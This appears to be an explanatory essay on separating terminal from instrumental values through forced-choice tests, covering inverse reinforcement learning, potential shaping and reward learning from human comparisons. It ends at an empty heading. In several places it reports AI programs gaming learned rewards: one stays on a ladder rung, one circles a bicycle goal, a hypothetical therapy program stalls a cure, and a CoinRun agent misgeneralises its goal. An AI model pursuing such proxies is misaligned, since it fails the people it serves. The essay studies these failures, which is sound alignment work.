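# Distinguishing terminal from instrumental values by forced choices

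## Ends, means and decision trees

A terminal value is the worth a state of affairs has for an agent apart from anything it leads to. An instrumental value is the worth a state has for an agent because of what the agent expects it to lead to. The everyday words for the pair are "ends" and "means", and psychologists often call an end an ultimate goal. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Agents often choose a means just as they would choose an end, so someone who sees only the choice may not be able to tell which it was.

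*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching what she chooses. One day she chooses vegetables over ice cream. Maybe she doesn't care for sweet food and enjoys vegetables more. Or maybe she dislikes the taste of vegetables but cares about her health and believes they are better for it.

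If Alice enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will keep serving her food she can't stand, and it will never look for the dessert that would have given her both things she wants. The opposite mistake is milder, and leaves an Alice who enjoys vegetables with a healthier ice cream she has no use for.

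### Utility and expected utility

English uses the verb "want" for both terminal and instrumental values, which makes them harder to tell apart. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a man who wants to save his sister's life and wants to give her penicillin. His first attempt at a definition is that we desire instrumental things only for their expected consequences, and terminal things without that condition.

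He then offers his own counterexample to the definition. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would weep and withhold the penicillin. His wish to save her therefore depends on consequences, so the definition, taken literally, absurdly implies that her life was never an end for him.

Yudkowsky's way out is to drop English and write down a small model of a decision. It has four parts:

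- the possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies);
- the possible actions (give penicillin, don't);
- a utility for each outcome (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies);
- the probability of each outcome given each action (she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't).

The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3, so the brother gives it.

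In this model, outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities, which are different quantities even though both are numbers. Penicillin has no utility here. Its appeal comes entirely from the probabilities, which represent what the brother believes. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it cures the disease, the expected utilities of using it and going without it would swap, but the utilities of the outcomes would stay the same.

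The distinction matters in an old argument about selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants her own happiness. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the way of trucks. The philosopher answers that such a mother still acted on the importance *she* attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, a programmer's term for putting one kind of quantity where another belongs. The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes the mother values and ended with a remark about how she ranked her actions. Any agent that makes choices ranks its actions somehow, so the remark doesn't show whether she wanted her own happiness or her son's life.

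However, the model is too simple for this purpose, as Yudkowsky himself says. Actions lead directly to outcomes, so no state can matter because of the *next* state, and the model therefore leaves out instrumental values. It also can't represent the black hole as following the sister's recovery, only as part of the same outcome. To represent either, the model must include the order of events.

### Reading a decision tree

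A decision tree shows the order of choices and chance events. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out the usual conventions. A square is a point where the agent chooses, and a circle is a chance event, with a probability on each branch leaving it. Every path ends in a final outcome. The penicillin case has one square with two branches, each leading to a circle that splits into "lives" and "dies".

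We read the tree forwards to see what might happen, and backwards to work out what to do. Working backwards, we give each circle the average value of its branches, weighted by their probabilities, and each square the value of its best branch. The value of any node is then the highest expected utility the agent can get from there on, assuming it keeps choosing well.

Tarsney puts utility only on the final outcomes. That suits his subject, which is power as a means, but it makes every earlier point in the tree worth only what it leads to. An agent who enjoys something along the way needs a number there too. Marklund and colleagues therefore attach one to every state and call it the reward. The word is slightly unfortunate, since nobody need hand anything over: a state's reward is just the number that stands for its terminal value. The total value of a state is its reward plus the rewards that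 the agent expects after it:

total value of a state = its reward + the expected total value of the next state

A decision tree might have three states in a row: being at home with a bad tooth (reward 0), sitting in the dentist's chair (−1), and having a sound tooth (10). The patient can stay at home or go to the dentist. In this example, the treatment always works.

| State | Reward | Expected afterwards | Total value |
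|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| In the chair | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Sound tooth | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The chair has a high total value and a negative reward. The patient will make an appointment, turn up on time and be annoyed if the dentist cancels, all to reach a state she dislikes. Suppose she believes instead that the treatment works only one time in twenty and otherwise does nothing. The chair's total value falls to −1 + 0.05 × 10 = −0.5, and she stays at home. The chair's reward is −1 in both cases. Only her beliefs about the environment have changed, meaning her beliefs about which states follow from which actions, and how probably. Those beliefs needn't be correct. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give a chess example of the same thing in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, where a player whose sole goal is to win wants to capture the queen only so far as she thinks the capture will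 lead to a win.

This also explains the black hole case. The sister's life keeps its positive reward whatever comes next, but the end of the Earth has an enormous negative one, and the value of saving her is their sum. The brother's refusal shows that the sum is negative. Her life could still be an end for him, because other parts of the sum can outweigh a terminal value.

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that adding up instrumental values may count the same good several times. The total values in the table sum to 28, but the patient who goes to the dentist collects rewards of 0, −1 and 10, for a total of 9. The 10 for the sound tooth is counted in all three rows.

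A worse error is to use a state's total value as its reward, as the assistant does when it concludes that the health-minded Alice likes vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do with an example of three states in a loop, whose rewards are 0, −1 and a large number. After the third state, the agent returns to the first and usually has to wait there a long time before it can move on, but it can stay in the middle state for as long as it likes. They prove that if a helper's estimate of the rewards includes any fixed share of total value, however small, then with a large enough reward in the third state and a long enough wait in the first, the helper will do the worst thing possible and keep the person in the middle state for ever.

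The dentist's chair example shows why. Suppose the patient has a one-in-a-hundred chance each day of getting from home to the chair, and the helper wrongly values the chair at 0.5 points instead of −1. The helper calculates that going round the loop earns about 0.10 points a day and sitting in the chair earns 0.5, so it books her in every day. She gets −1 a day, when the loop would have given her about 0.09.

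Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only this small example, but they point to a real case much like it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a program on rewards learned from human feedback, which gave credit for getting close to the key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

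### Forced options

A decision tree lists the agent's options, and outside a laboratory the list is usually wrong. In her own kitchen, Alice can eat both dishes, eat neither, or order pizza. If she eats nothing, an observer learns that she preferred this to eating either dish, but not which dish she prefers. If she eats both, the observer also learns little about which she prefers.

A forced option is a choice in which the agent must take one of the listed branches and can neither decline nor have both. The phrase comes from William James's *The Will to Believe*, where he applied it to hypotheses offered for belief. He contrasted it with the choice between going out with or without an umbrella, which one can avoid by staying in. James's own example of a forced option, accepting a truth or going without it, logically allows no third possibility. A choice between vegetables and ice cream does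 allow one, so an experimenter has to remove it, say by locking the pantry and serving only one dish.

Forcing the choice gives a cleaner comparison, but it still compares total values. The health-minded Alice and the vegetable lover will both take the vegetables, whether or not there is a pantry. To tell them apart, we also have to change what follows each branch of the tree.

### Wanting, being good, and having a cause

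The question of what an agent wants for its own sake is closely related to the questions of what is good in itself and what caused the agent to have the want, but the three have different answers.

Questions about goodness form a similar chain. Exercise is good because it promotes health, and we can then ask why health is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows such chains until they reach something that "just is" good, from which the earlier links get their goodness. A chain of wants also ends, but it ends at a fact about what a particular agent wants. A spiteful man may want his rival's misery for its own sake, and we need not conclude that misery is good. Similarly, Alice may want health as an end whether or not moral philosophers consider it intrinsically good.

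The methods are also easy to confuse because they look alike. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed to find out what is good in itself by imagining each thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. Forced-choice tests also isolate a state from its surroundings, but they record what an agent chooses, whereas Moore wanted a judgement about the state's worth.

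Some philosophers would narrow the gap, because they hold that to want a thing is to believe it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this view and several rivals. On the most widely held of these, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rats are a problem for the belief view, because they seem to want to get away from cats but hardly seem to have a concept of goodness. The disposition view fits tests by choice best, since making a choice is acting on such a disposition. Other philosophers tie wanting to pleasure. On their view, a creature that could feel but never act might still want things, and a choice is only a sign of a want. They can still use the tests, but they need an extra premise that connects what the agent does with what it would enjoy.

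Hunger is the stock example of a want whose cause may differ from its end. Natural selection gave animals an appetite for food because animals that ate left more offspring. It doesn't follow that an animal eats *in order to* leave offspring. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolutionary biologists explain built-in desires for food and play as wants that bear only indirectly on genetic fitness. These wants arose because of their effects, but the animal may now want food and play as ends.

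Selection could in principle have produced an agent that cared only about its genetic fitness. Yudkowsky points out that such an agent would still eat, as a means to fitness, just as people open car doors to get out without valuing the opening for its own sake. The same evolutionary pressure could produce an animal that values eating for its own sake or one that eats only as a means. The history of a want, whether selection, upbringing or training, therefore doesn't settle whether the agent now values its object terminally or instrumentally.

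### States with both kinds of value

The definitions allow a state to have both kinds of value at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the goodness of helping people in need is derivative "at least in part", and people's wants can be partly derivative too. Alice may enjoy vegetables and also eat them for her health. Philosophers dispute exactly what "for its own sake" covers, but on any reading many ordinary wants are mixed.

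So asking whether a state is an end or a means will often get a poor answer, and it is better to ask how much of its total value is reward. Suppose the dentist's chair has a total value of 9 for each of two patients. For the patient in the table, the reward is −1 for the chair and what follows is worth 10. The other patient likes the dentist, so the reward is 8 for the visit itself and the benefit to the tooth is worth 1. Both keep their appointments, but if the treatment stopped working altogether, the chair would be worth −1 to the first patient and 8 to the second, and only the second would still come.

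## Why ordinary choices do not separate ends from means

Both dental patients keep their appointments because going to the dentist has the same total value for each. Alice's choice of vegetables can hide the same kind of difference. The table below uses invented numbers to describe three possible Alices. For all three, vegetables bring health and ice cream doesn't.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
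|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for vegetables | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Reward for ice cream | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward for health | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total value of vegetables | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total value of ice cream | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Agent A enjoys vegetables and doesn't care about her health. Agent B dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health. Agent C enjoys them and also cares about her health. All three choose the vegetables, by 3 to 1, 4 to 2 and 7 to 1 respectively. Watching one of them make this choice at lunch every day for a year would tell an observer no more about her reasons than watching her once.

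Measuring how strongly each agent prefers vegetables would let the observer pick out agent C, but not tell which of agents A and B enjoys her lunch and which puts up with it. Suppose the agents sometimes take the worse option by mistake, and do so more often when the two options are close in total value. A common model of this, the logistic rule, puts the probability of choosing vegetables at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the total value of vegetables minus that of ice cream. Agent C then takes vegetables about 99.8% of the time, while agents A and B both take them about 88% of the time.

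### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the condition those rewards must meet. Behaviour is optimal exactly when the agent could never expect a higher total reward by taking a different action once and then returning to its usual course. Each such detour gives one inequality, and any rewards that satisfy all the inequalities fit the behaviour.

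Alice's only detour is to take the ice cream, so there is one inequality:

reward for vegetables + reward for health ≥ reward for ice cream

The rewards of agents A, B and C all satisfy it, and so do infinitely many others. Another lunch at the same table gives the same inequality. Longer decision trees give more inequalities but don't solve the general problem. Amin and Singh credit Ng and Russell with noticing that infinitely many reward functions may fit any behaviour observed in one fixed environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour doesn't rule out rival assignments of rewards that fit equally well.

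Some of this freedom is harmless. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

No experiment can strictly rule out that an agent is also indifferent to everything. If an agent has the same reward for every state, any behaviour is optimal for it, so Alice may have no preferences and have happened to pick the vegetables each time. Amin and Singh set this possibility aside, along with the choice of units.

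That leaves rewards that really differ and would lead to different behaviour in another environment, as those of agents A and B would. Amin and Singh call this problem experimental unidentifiability because it comes from running too narrow an experiment, and they remedy it by changing the environment.

Ng and Russell instead suggested choosing among the rewards that fit, using rules of thumb that favour whichever rewards put the observed behaviour furthest ahead of the alternatives. If we apply such a rule to Alice and limit each reward to the range from −5 to 5, the vegetables come out furthest ahead when they and health each have a reward of 5 and ice cream has −5. The rule therefore gives the same answer for all three agents, and for agent B it gets the sign of two of the three rewards wrong. It may still be good enough to predict what Alice will choose for lunch, or to build a machine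 that copies her, but we can't use it to learn what she wants for its own sake.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the ambiguity unsurprising, since people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. They doubt that anyone will ever remove it completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Chess may be one such domain. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning* that we can write down a typical chess player's rewards as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. But we know this because we know why people play chess, and we didn't have to infer it from their moves.

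### Potential shaping

A general method for producing rival rewards connects agents A and B. Ng, Harada and Russell published it in 1999 as potential shaping, although the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the underlying result to Porteus in 1975.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the definition. We assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. Any numbers will do, except that a state where everything ends must have a potential of 0. We then change the reward for every step from a state s to a next state s′:

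new reward for the step = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Rewards here belong to steps, so we can count a state's reward as earned on the step into that state. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait.

Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. After discounting, the recipe adds the following amounts to its total:

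- on the first step, γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀);
- on the second step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁);
- on the third step, γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Each state's potential is added on the step into the state and subtracted on the step out of it, so the middle terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the path never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, because γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, since there are finitely many of them. If the path ends, the last potential is zero. Either way, the agent's total changes by −Φ(s₀), whichever path it took.

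The agent is already in s₀ when it chooses, so it cannot change Φ(s₀). Every course of action gains or loses the same amount, so the best one before the change is still the best one after it. This also holds when outcomes are random, because adding the same amount to every path adds that amount to the average. The same argument applies from any later state, so the best actions stay the same there too.

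To turn agent A into agent B, we set the potential to −1 for the start of lunch, −5 for vegetables, and 0 for ice cream and health. Lunch is short, so we can let γ be 1. The new rewards are:

- for vegetables, 3 + (−5) − (−1) = −1;
- for health, 0 + 0 − (−5) = 5;
- for ice cream, 1 + 0 − (−1) = 2.

These are agent B's rewards. The start has a potential of −1, so both totals go up by 1, from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2, and the gap between them stays at 2. This is why the two agents slip equally often. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version: even if we knew exactly how often a logistic chooser takes each action in every state, we couldn't exclude any shaped version of its rewards. (We also couldn't exclude versions that shift reward between the chance outcomes of a single step and keep the average the same.)

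Potential shaping lets us move reward from an end to the steps before it, or the other way round. In the dentist example, the chair had a reward of −1 and the sound tooth had 10. With a potential of 10 on the chair and 0 everywhere else, the reward for the step into the chair becomes −1 + 10 = 9, and the reward for the step to the sound tooth becomes 10 − 10 = 0. A patient with these new rewards values the chair and is indifferent to her teeth, but she books the same appointments as the original patient.

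Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes it as showing that potential shaping is the only addition to the rewards that keeps the best actions the same under all transition rules. This seems to make it harder to tell agents A and B apart, since it implies that agents whose rewards differ by shaping will act alike in every environment.

However, the result assumes that we shape every possible step, including steps that nobody can currently take. If vegetables stopped bringing health, a fully shaped version of agent A would still collect 5 points on the step away from the vegetables, wherever that step led. Agent B would lose her 5 points, because she gets them for being healthy. The two agents therefore match only while vegetables bring health.

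So it matters that terminal value belongs to states. Skalse and colleagues note that making rewards depend only on the state reduces the kinds of shaping possible in most environments, but usually doesn't rule out shaping entirely. Amin and Singh assume rewards of this kind and prove that two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in *every* environment can differ only in their units and an added constant.

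### When a program takes total value for reward

Many programs that learn from human choices do not leave open whether a choice reflects an end or a means, as an observer aware of the ambiguity could. In a method Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, the program estimates the rewards that best explain them. The method assumes that the person scores each clip by adding up the rewards of the states it shows, then picks between the clips by applying the logistic rule to their scores.

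People probably don't score clips like that. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid, with a treasure in one corner and no reward anywhere else. If two clips both end before the robot reaches the treasure, the program's assumption implies that a person should be indifferent between them, because both contain zero reward. But people are likely to prefer the clip in which the robot heads towards the treasure, because they are thinking about where it will end up.

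There is some evidence that people do think this way. According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people who train an agent with rewards and punishments often use them to show how good an action is compared with the best one available. An agent that treats this feedback as plain reward can learn to stay in states that have no reward.

Marklund and colleagues work out what the program will learn if people choose by total value. Their theorem has these conditions:

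- the person scores a clip by the rewards of the states it passes through, plus the total value of the state where it ends, and then chooses by the logistic rule;
- the program assumes that the person goes by reward alone;
- each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state;
- the comparisons link all the states, so that a chain of them connects any state to any other;
- the supply of comparisons is unlimited.

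The program's estimate of each state's reward is then actually the state's total value plus a constant that has no effect on anything the program does.

Both clips begin in the same state, so that state's reward cancels. How often the person picks each clip therefore depends only on the difference in total value between the two states where the clips end. The program fits those frequencies with a difference in *reward* between the same two states. The logistic rule gives a different frequency for every difference, so the program can reproduce her choices only if its estimated difference in reward equals her difference in total value. The chains of comparisons then extend this equality to every pair of states.

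Here is what such a program would conclude from many lunches with each agent:

| Reward for vegetables minus reward for ice cream | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Difference the program infers | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The program is right about agent A, because she cares about nothing that comes after lunch. It overestimates agent C's taste for vegetables by a factor of six, and it gets the direction of agent B's taste wrong.

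The result assumes strict conditions and unlimited data. But more data would only bring the program closer to the wrong answer, because it is built on the false assumption that people score clips by reward alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people did score clips this way, and made errors exactly as the logistic rule predicts, comparisons between clips of every length would determine the reward of every step that can happen. So the method can recover the rewards of people who judge only what a clip shows, but not of people who also consider what would come after it.

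The third condition matters less than it may seem. Marklund and colleagues expect that with longer clips the program would learn a blend of reward and total value. That error is smaller, but even a small error can do great damage. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a different learning model, which estimates reward and total value separately and allows for mistaken beliefs.

### What the mistake costs

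The three-state loop from Marklund and colleagues, with its rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M, shows the cost in numbers. Each attempt to leave the first state succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent waits there for 1/ε steps on average. A full trip takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1, which works out at

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

Now suppose a program has the first and third rewards right but credits the middle state with M/20. This looks like a modest error, as the program still rates the end twenty times as highly as the means. Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100:

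| | Going round the loop | Staying in the middle state |
|---|---|---|
| Points per step, as the program counts them | 1.03 | 5 |
| Points per step in fact | 0.97 | −1 |

The program moves to the middle state and stays there permanently. A bigger prize wouldn't make it leave, because M/20 grows in proportion to M, but a shorter wait would. With these estimates, the program stays only if ε is below 1/19. If one attempt in ten succeeded, it would estimate 8.75 points a step for the loop and 5 for staying, so it would go round the loop as the person wants.

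The program does worse if it learns its rewards from choices that meet the conditions of the theorem. With the same M and ε, it would learn estimates of about 0, 97 and 99 for the three states. These are total values measured against the long-run average, because a plain sum would grow forever in an endless loop. The means now looks almost as good as the end, and the program can collect the estimated reward for the means at every step by staying in the middle state. Marklund and colleagues prove that it will stay there whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. The loop is worth completing only if M is greater than 1, so in nearly every case where the person would want the program to complete it, the program will stay in the middle state instead.

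Potential shaping also credits the middle state, but it does no such harm because the agent gains the state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving. If the agent stays there, the potential is added and subtracted on the same step, so with γ equal to 1 the agent still gets −1 each time. The mistaken program adds a credit of M/20 at every step without ever subtracting it.

A 1998 experiment went wrong in this way. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to steer a bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. Marklund and colleagues recount that the program learned to circle the goal at varying distances and never finished the ride. Circling can build up reward only if riding away loses less than riding back gains. If the reward had been the change in a potential that rises towards the goal, the gains and losses around each loop would have cancelled.

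Marklund and colleagues expect problems when an agent can't visit high-reward states very often but can easily revisit a state that has high total value and low reward. Their hypothetical example is a program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask a patient to go without washing their hands, at first for perhaps a minute and then for longer and longer. A program that learned from therapists' choices might count each short abstention as a success in itself. A cure would end the treatment and prevent any more of these successes, so the program would do best by its own measure if it kept asking for one more minute and never moved on. The company running it would surely notice and correct this fault, but the program might then get stuck at another step on the way to a cure.

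## Forced options that cut a state off from its consequences

Agents A and B will keep making the same choice as long as vegetables bring health. To tell them apart, an observer has to break that link and have them choose again.

Sometimes an accident cuts a state off from its consequences. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate and pockets his car keys so that he can drive to a supermarket that sells it. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. He no longer has a reason to drive, so he has no reason to get into the car or carry the keys either. If he drove there anyway, we would suspect that he enjoys driving or wants something else from the shop.

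Experimenters can't wait for a chance event, such as an earthquake, to separate a state from its usual consequences, and they need to keep people from avoiding the choice. They therefore make people choose between options and control what follows each one.

### Three tests

Suppose a cook can separate nutrition from taste. He has a tasteless pill that does as much for health as a plate of vegetables, and he can grow vegetables that taste normal but contain no nutrients. He tells the diner exactly what is in each meal, and she must eat one of the two on offer. He can then run three tests:

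- In the equal-consequence test, both branches lead to the same later states. The diner chooses between ordinary vegetables and ice cream with the pill, and will be healthy either way.
- In the dead-end test, the cook offers the vegetables with their usual consequence removed. The diner chooses between nutrient-free vegetables and ordinary ice cream, and neither does her health any good.
- In the separation test, she chooses between the vegetables without the health and the health without the vegetables. One meal is nutrient-free vegetables and the other is plain crackers with the pill. We'll suppose that crackers have a reward of 0 for everyone.

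The table shows which meal agents A, B and C choose, with the total value of the chosen meal first and that of the rejected meal second.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lunch | vegetables, 3 to 1 | vegetables, 4 to 2 | vegetables, 7 to 1 |
| Equal-consequence test | vegetables, 3 to 1 | ice cream, 7 to 4 | vegetables, 7 to 6 |
| Dead-end test | vegetables, 3 to 1 | ice cream, 2 to −1 | vegetables, 2 to 1 |
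| Separation test | vegetables, 3 to 0 | crackers and pill, 5 to −1 | crackers and pill, 5 to 2 |

Agent B switches to ice cream as soon as it makes her just as healthy, and also when vegetables stop making her healthy.

Let v, i and h be an agent's rewards for vegetables, ice cream and health. At an ordinary lunch she compares v + h with i. In the equal-consequence test she compares v + h with i + h, and in the dead-end test she compares v with i. The two tests agree because adding h to both options leaves the difference between them at v − i, so either test shows which food has the higher reward. The true value of v − i is 2 for agent A, −3 for agent B and 1 for agent C. The program that learned from ordinary lunches got this difference wrong for agents B and C.

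Neither of these tests can distinguish agent A from agent C, because h cancels in one and is missing from the other. The separation test can, because it compares v with h directly. Agent A takes the vegetables, while agent C gives up a food she likes for her health. Two tests are therefore enough to distinguish all three agents, as long as one is the separation test. Agent A takes vegetables both times, agent B neither time, and agent C takes them over ice cream but not over health.

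The equal-consequence test has a practical advantage if people choose by total value, as Marklund and Van Roy suppose. When two stretches of events end in the same state, the value a person assigns to that state cancels, even if it rests on a mistake. In their version of the robot-and-treasure example, each step carries a small penalty. A person may wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, and so prefer a clip in which it walks away from the treasure. But if she compares two clips that end on the same square, one after a single step and the other after a three-step detour, her belief about the edges doesn't matter, and she will pick the shorter clip. Similarly, the cook doesn't have to know what a diner hopes to do with her good health, provided the diner believes that both meals will make her equally healthy.

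### What switching and persisting prove

When agent B switches to ice cream, an observer learns that she has a lower reward for vegetables than for ice cream, and that she was eating the vegetables at least partly as a means. At the ordinary lunch v + h was greater than i, so h must be greater than i − v. This means health is worth enough to her to make up for the worse meal.

However, a diner who switches may still value vegetables terminally. For example, a diner with rewards of 3 for vegetables, 4 for ice cream and 2 for health would take vegetables at an ordinary lunch, by 5 to 4, and switch to ice cream in the equal-consequence test, by 6 to 5. But because she likes vegetables, she would take them over crackers and the pill in the separation test, by 3 to 2. An observer who saw only the switch might class her with agent B, who can't stand vegetables. Serving crackers instead of ice cream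 in the dead-end test would correct this mistake, and by varying the alternative further the observer could estimate how much she likes vegetables.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it to move through small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, leaving the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a maze with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

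In the maze without a door, three-quarters of the model's wrong moves were towards the key, which suggests that fetching it could take extra steps. The results from that maze therefore don't show that the model was usually indifferent to useless keys. In the maze with two routes, fetching the key took no extra steps, so even a slight attraction could decide the route. The mazes differed in other ways too, so we can't calculate the strength of the attraction from these two figures. The attraction also may not be a terminal value, because a model trained on human writing could well have learned to treat keys as useful.

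Persisting is weaker evidence than switching. When agent C keeps eating vegetables in the equal-consequence test, her choice shows that she doesn't need the health benefit to prefer them to ice cream, but not that she is indifferent to her health, which she values more than the vegetables.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns the equal-consequence test into a definition of intention. In the first version, an agent intends an outcome of her action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for her. For example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the process. He would leave the garage standing if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were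 going to be destroyed either way.

They then describe a case that this version gets wrong. A woman gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the gift costs her 5. Giving is worth 9 − 5 = 4, and keeping the money is worth 0. If her friends will admire her whatever she does, giving is still worth 4 and keeping the money is worth 3, so she gives. The same is true of the other two benefits. An observer who guaranteed the benefits one at a time would see her give each time, and might conclude that she gives for the sake of giving. But if she is sure of two of the benefits, keeping the money is worth 6 and giving is still worth 4, so she keeps the money.

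Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good, and count every outcome in such a set as intended. All three of the woman's reasons qualify. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but that outcome doesn't qualify because it isn't needed in any such set.

Their caution also applies to an experiment with *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues tested a program that had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still headed for the end of the level. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for going there, though it could have been one reason among several. Another program, which had trained with coins in many different places, no longer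 headed for the end of the level when a coin was right in front of it. This is evidence that it had been going there to get the coin.

### Consequences that nobody removed

Agent D dislikes vegetables as much as agent B does, and she doesn't care about her health. She eats vegetables because her mother approves when she does. Her rewards are −1 for vegetables, 2 for ice cream, 0 for health and 5 for her mother's approval.

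All three tests change only what happens to agent D's health, which is worth nothing to her. Vegetables are therefore worth −1 + 5 = 4 to her in every test. She takes them over ice cream by 4 to 2 in both the equal-consequence and dead-end tests, and over crackers and the pill by 4 to 0. An observer would see her make the same choices as agent A, who loves vegetables. To tell them apart, he has to change something other than health, such as her mother's approval. If her mother will approve of either meal, agent D takes the ice cream by 7 to 4, and agent A still takes the vegetables.

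If an agent still chooses a state after we remove some of its consequences, we can call the state terminal only relative to those consequences. No experimenter can remove every possible later consequence, so a forced choice can't establish terminal value in the full sense. It can show that vegetables are terminal relative to health, or relative to both health and a mother's approval.

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, ran an equal-consequence test with real money. Each participant could give some of her money to a charity of her choice. The experimenters had fixed in advance how much the charity would receive, so for every dollar she gave, they gave one dollar less. Someone who cared only about how much the charity got would have no reason to give anything. Yet about 57% of participants gave. The average gift was 20% of a participant's money across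 all participants, and about 35% among those who gave.

These donors didn't need the charity to gain from their gifts. The result fits the hypothesis that people get a "warm glow" from giving. But each gift also saved the experimenters money, and it may have impressed them or spared the donor some guilt. Some donors may have wanted to give for its own sake, while others may have been more like agent D. If the donors understood the rules, the experiment does rule out the view that all of them gave only to increase the charity's income.

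An observer can use a series of tests to narrow down which states a person values terminally, but he may have to remove several consequences at once. Suppose a diner dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health and for her mother's approval. Her rewards are −1 for vegetables, 2 for ice cream and 5 for each of the two benefits. If vegetables lose only one of these benefits, she still chooses them over ice cream, by 4 to 2. She chooses ice cream, by 2 to −1, only when both benefits are gone, so removing one at a time would never show that she dislikes vegetables.

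Ten possible consequences give 1,023 combinations to remove, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every one is infeasible. Removing all ten together first is quicker. If the diner still takes the vegetables, she needed none of the ten, either alone or in combination. If she switches, the observer can restore the consequences one at a time, and then in pairs, until she goes back to vegetables. Restoring either benefit is enough for the diner who has two motives, but the observer would have to restore two consequences for the woman who gives to charity.

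This procedure requires a list of possible reasons, and the true one may not be on it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that attempts to find an agent's goals, whether from its behaviour or its internal workings, assume we can list the goals it might have. Forced-choice tests are open to this objection, because an observer who has never heard of agent D's mother won't think of removing her approval.

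Still, each test makes it harder to explain a persistent choice by an unknown consequence. If a diner keeps choosing vegetables over ice cream when she eats alone, when nobody will ever know, and when both meals have the same effect on her health, any unknown consequence that explains her choice must follow from the vegetables, but not the ice cream, in all of these situations. Such a consequence may exist, but the observer has ruled out the obvious candidates.

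### The same tests on a causal diagram

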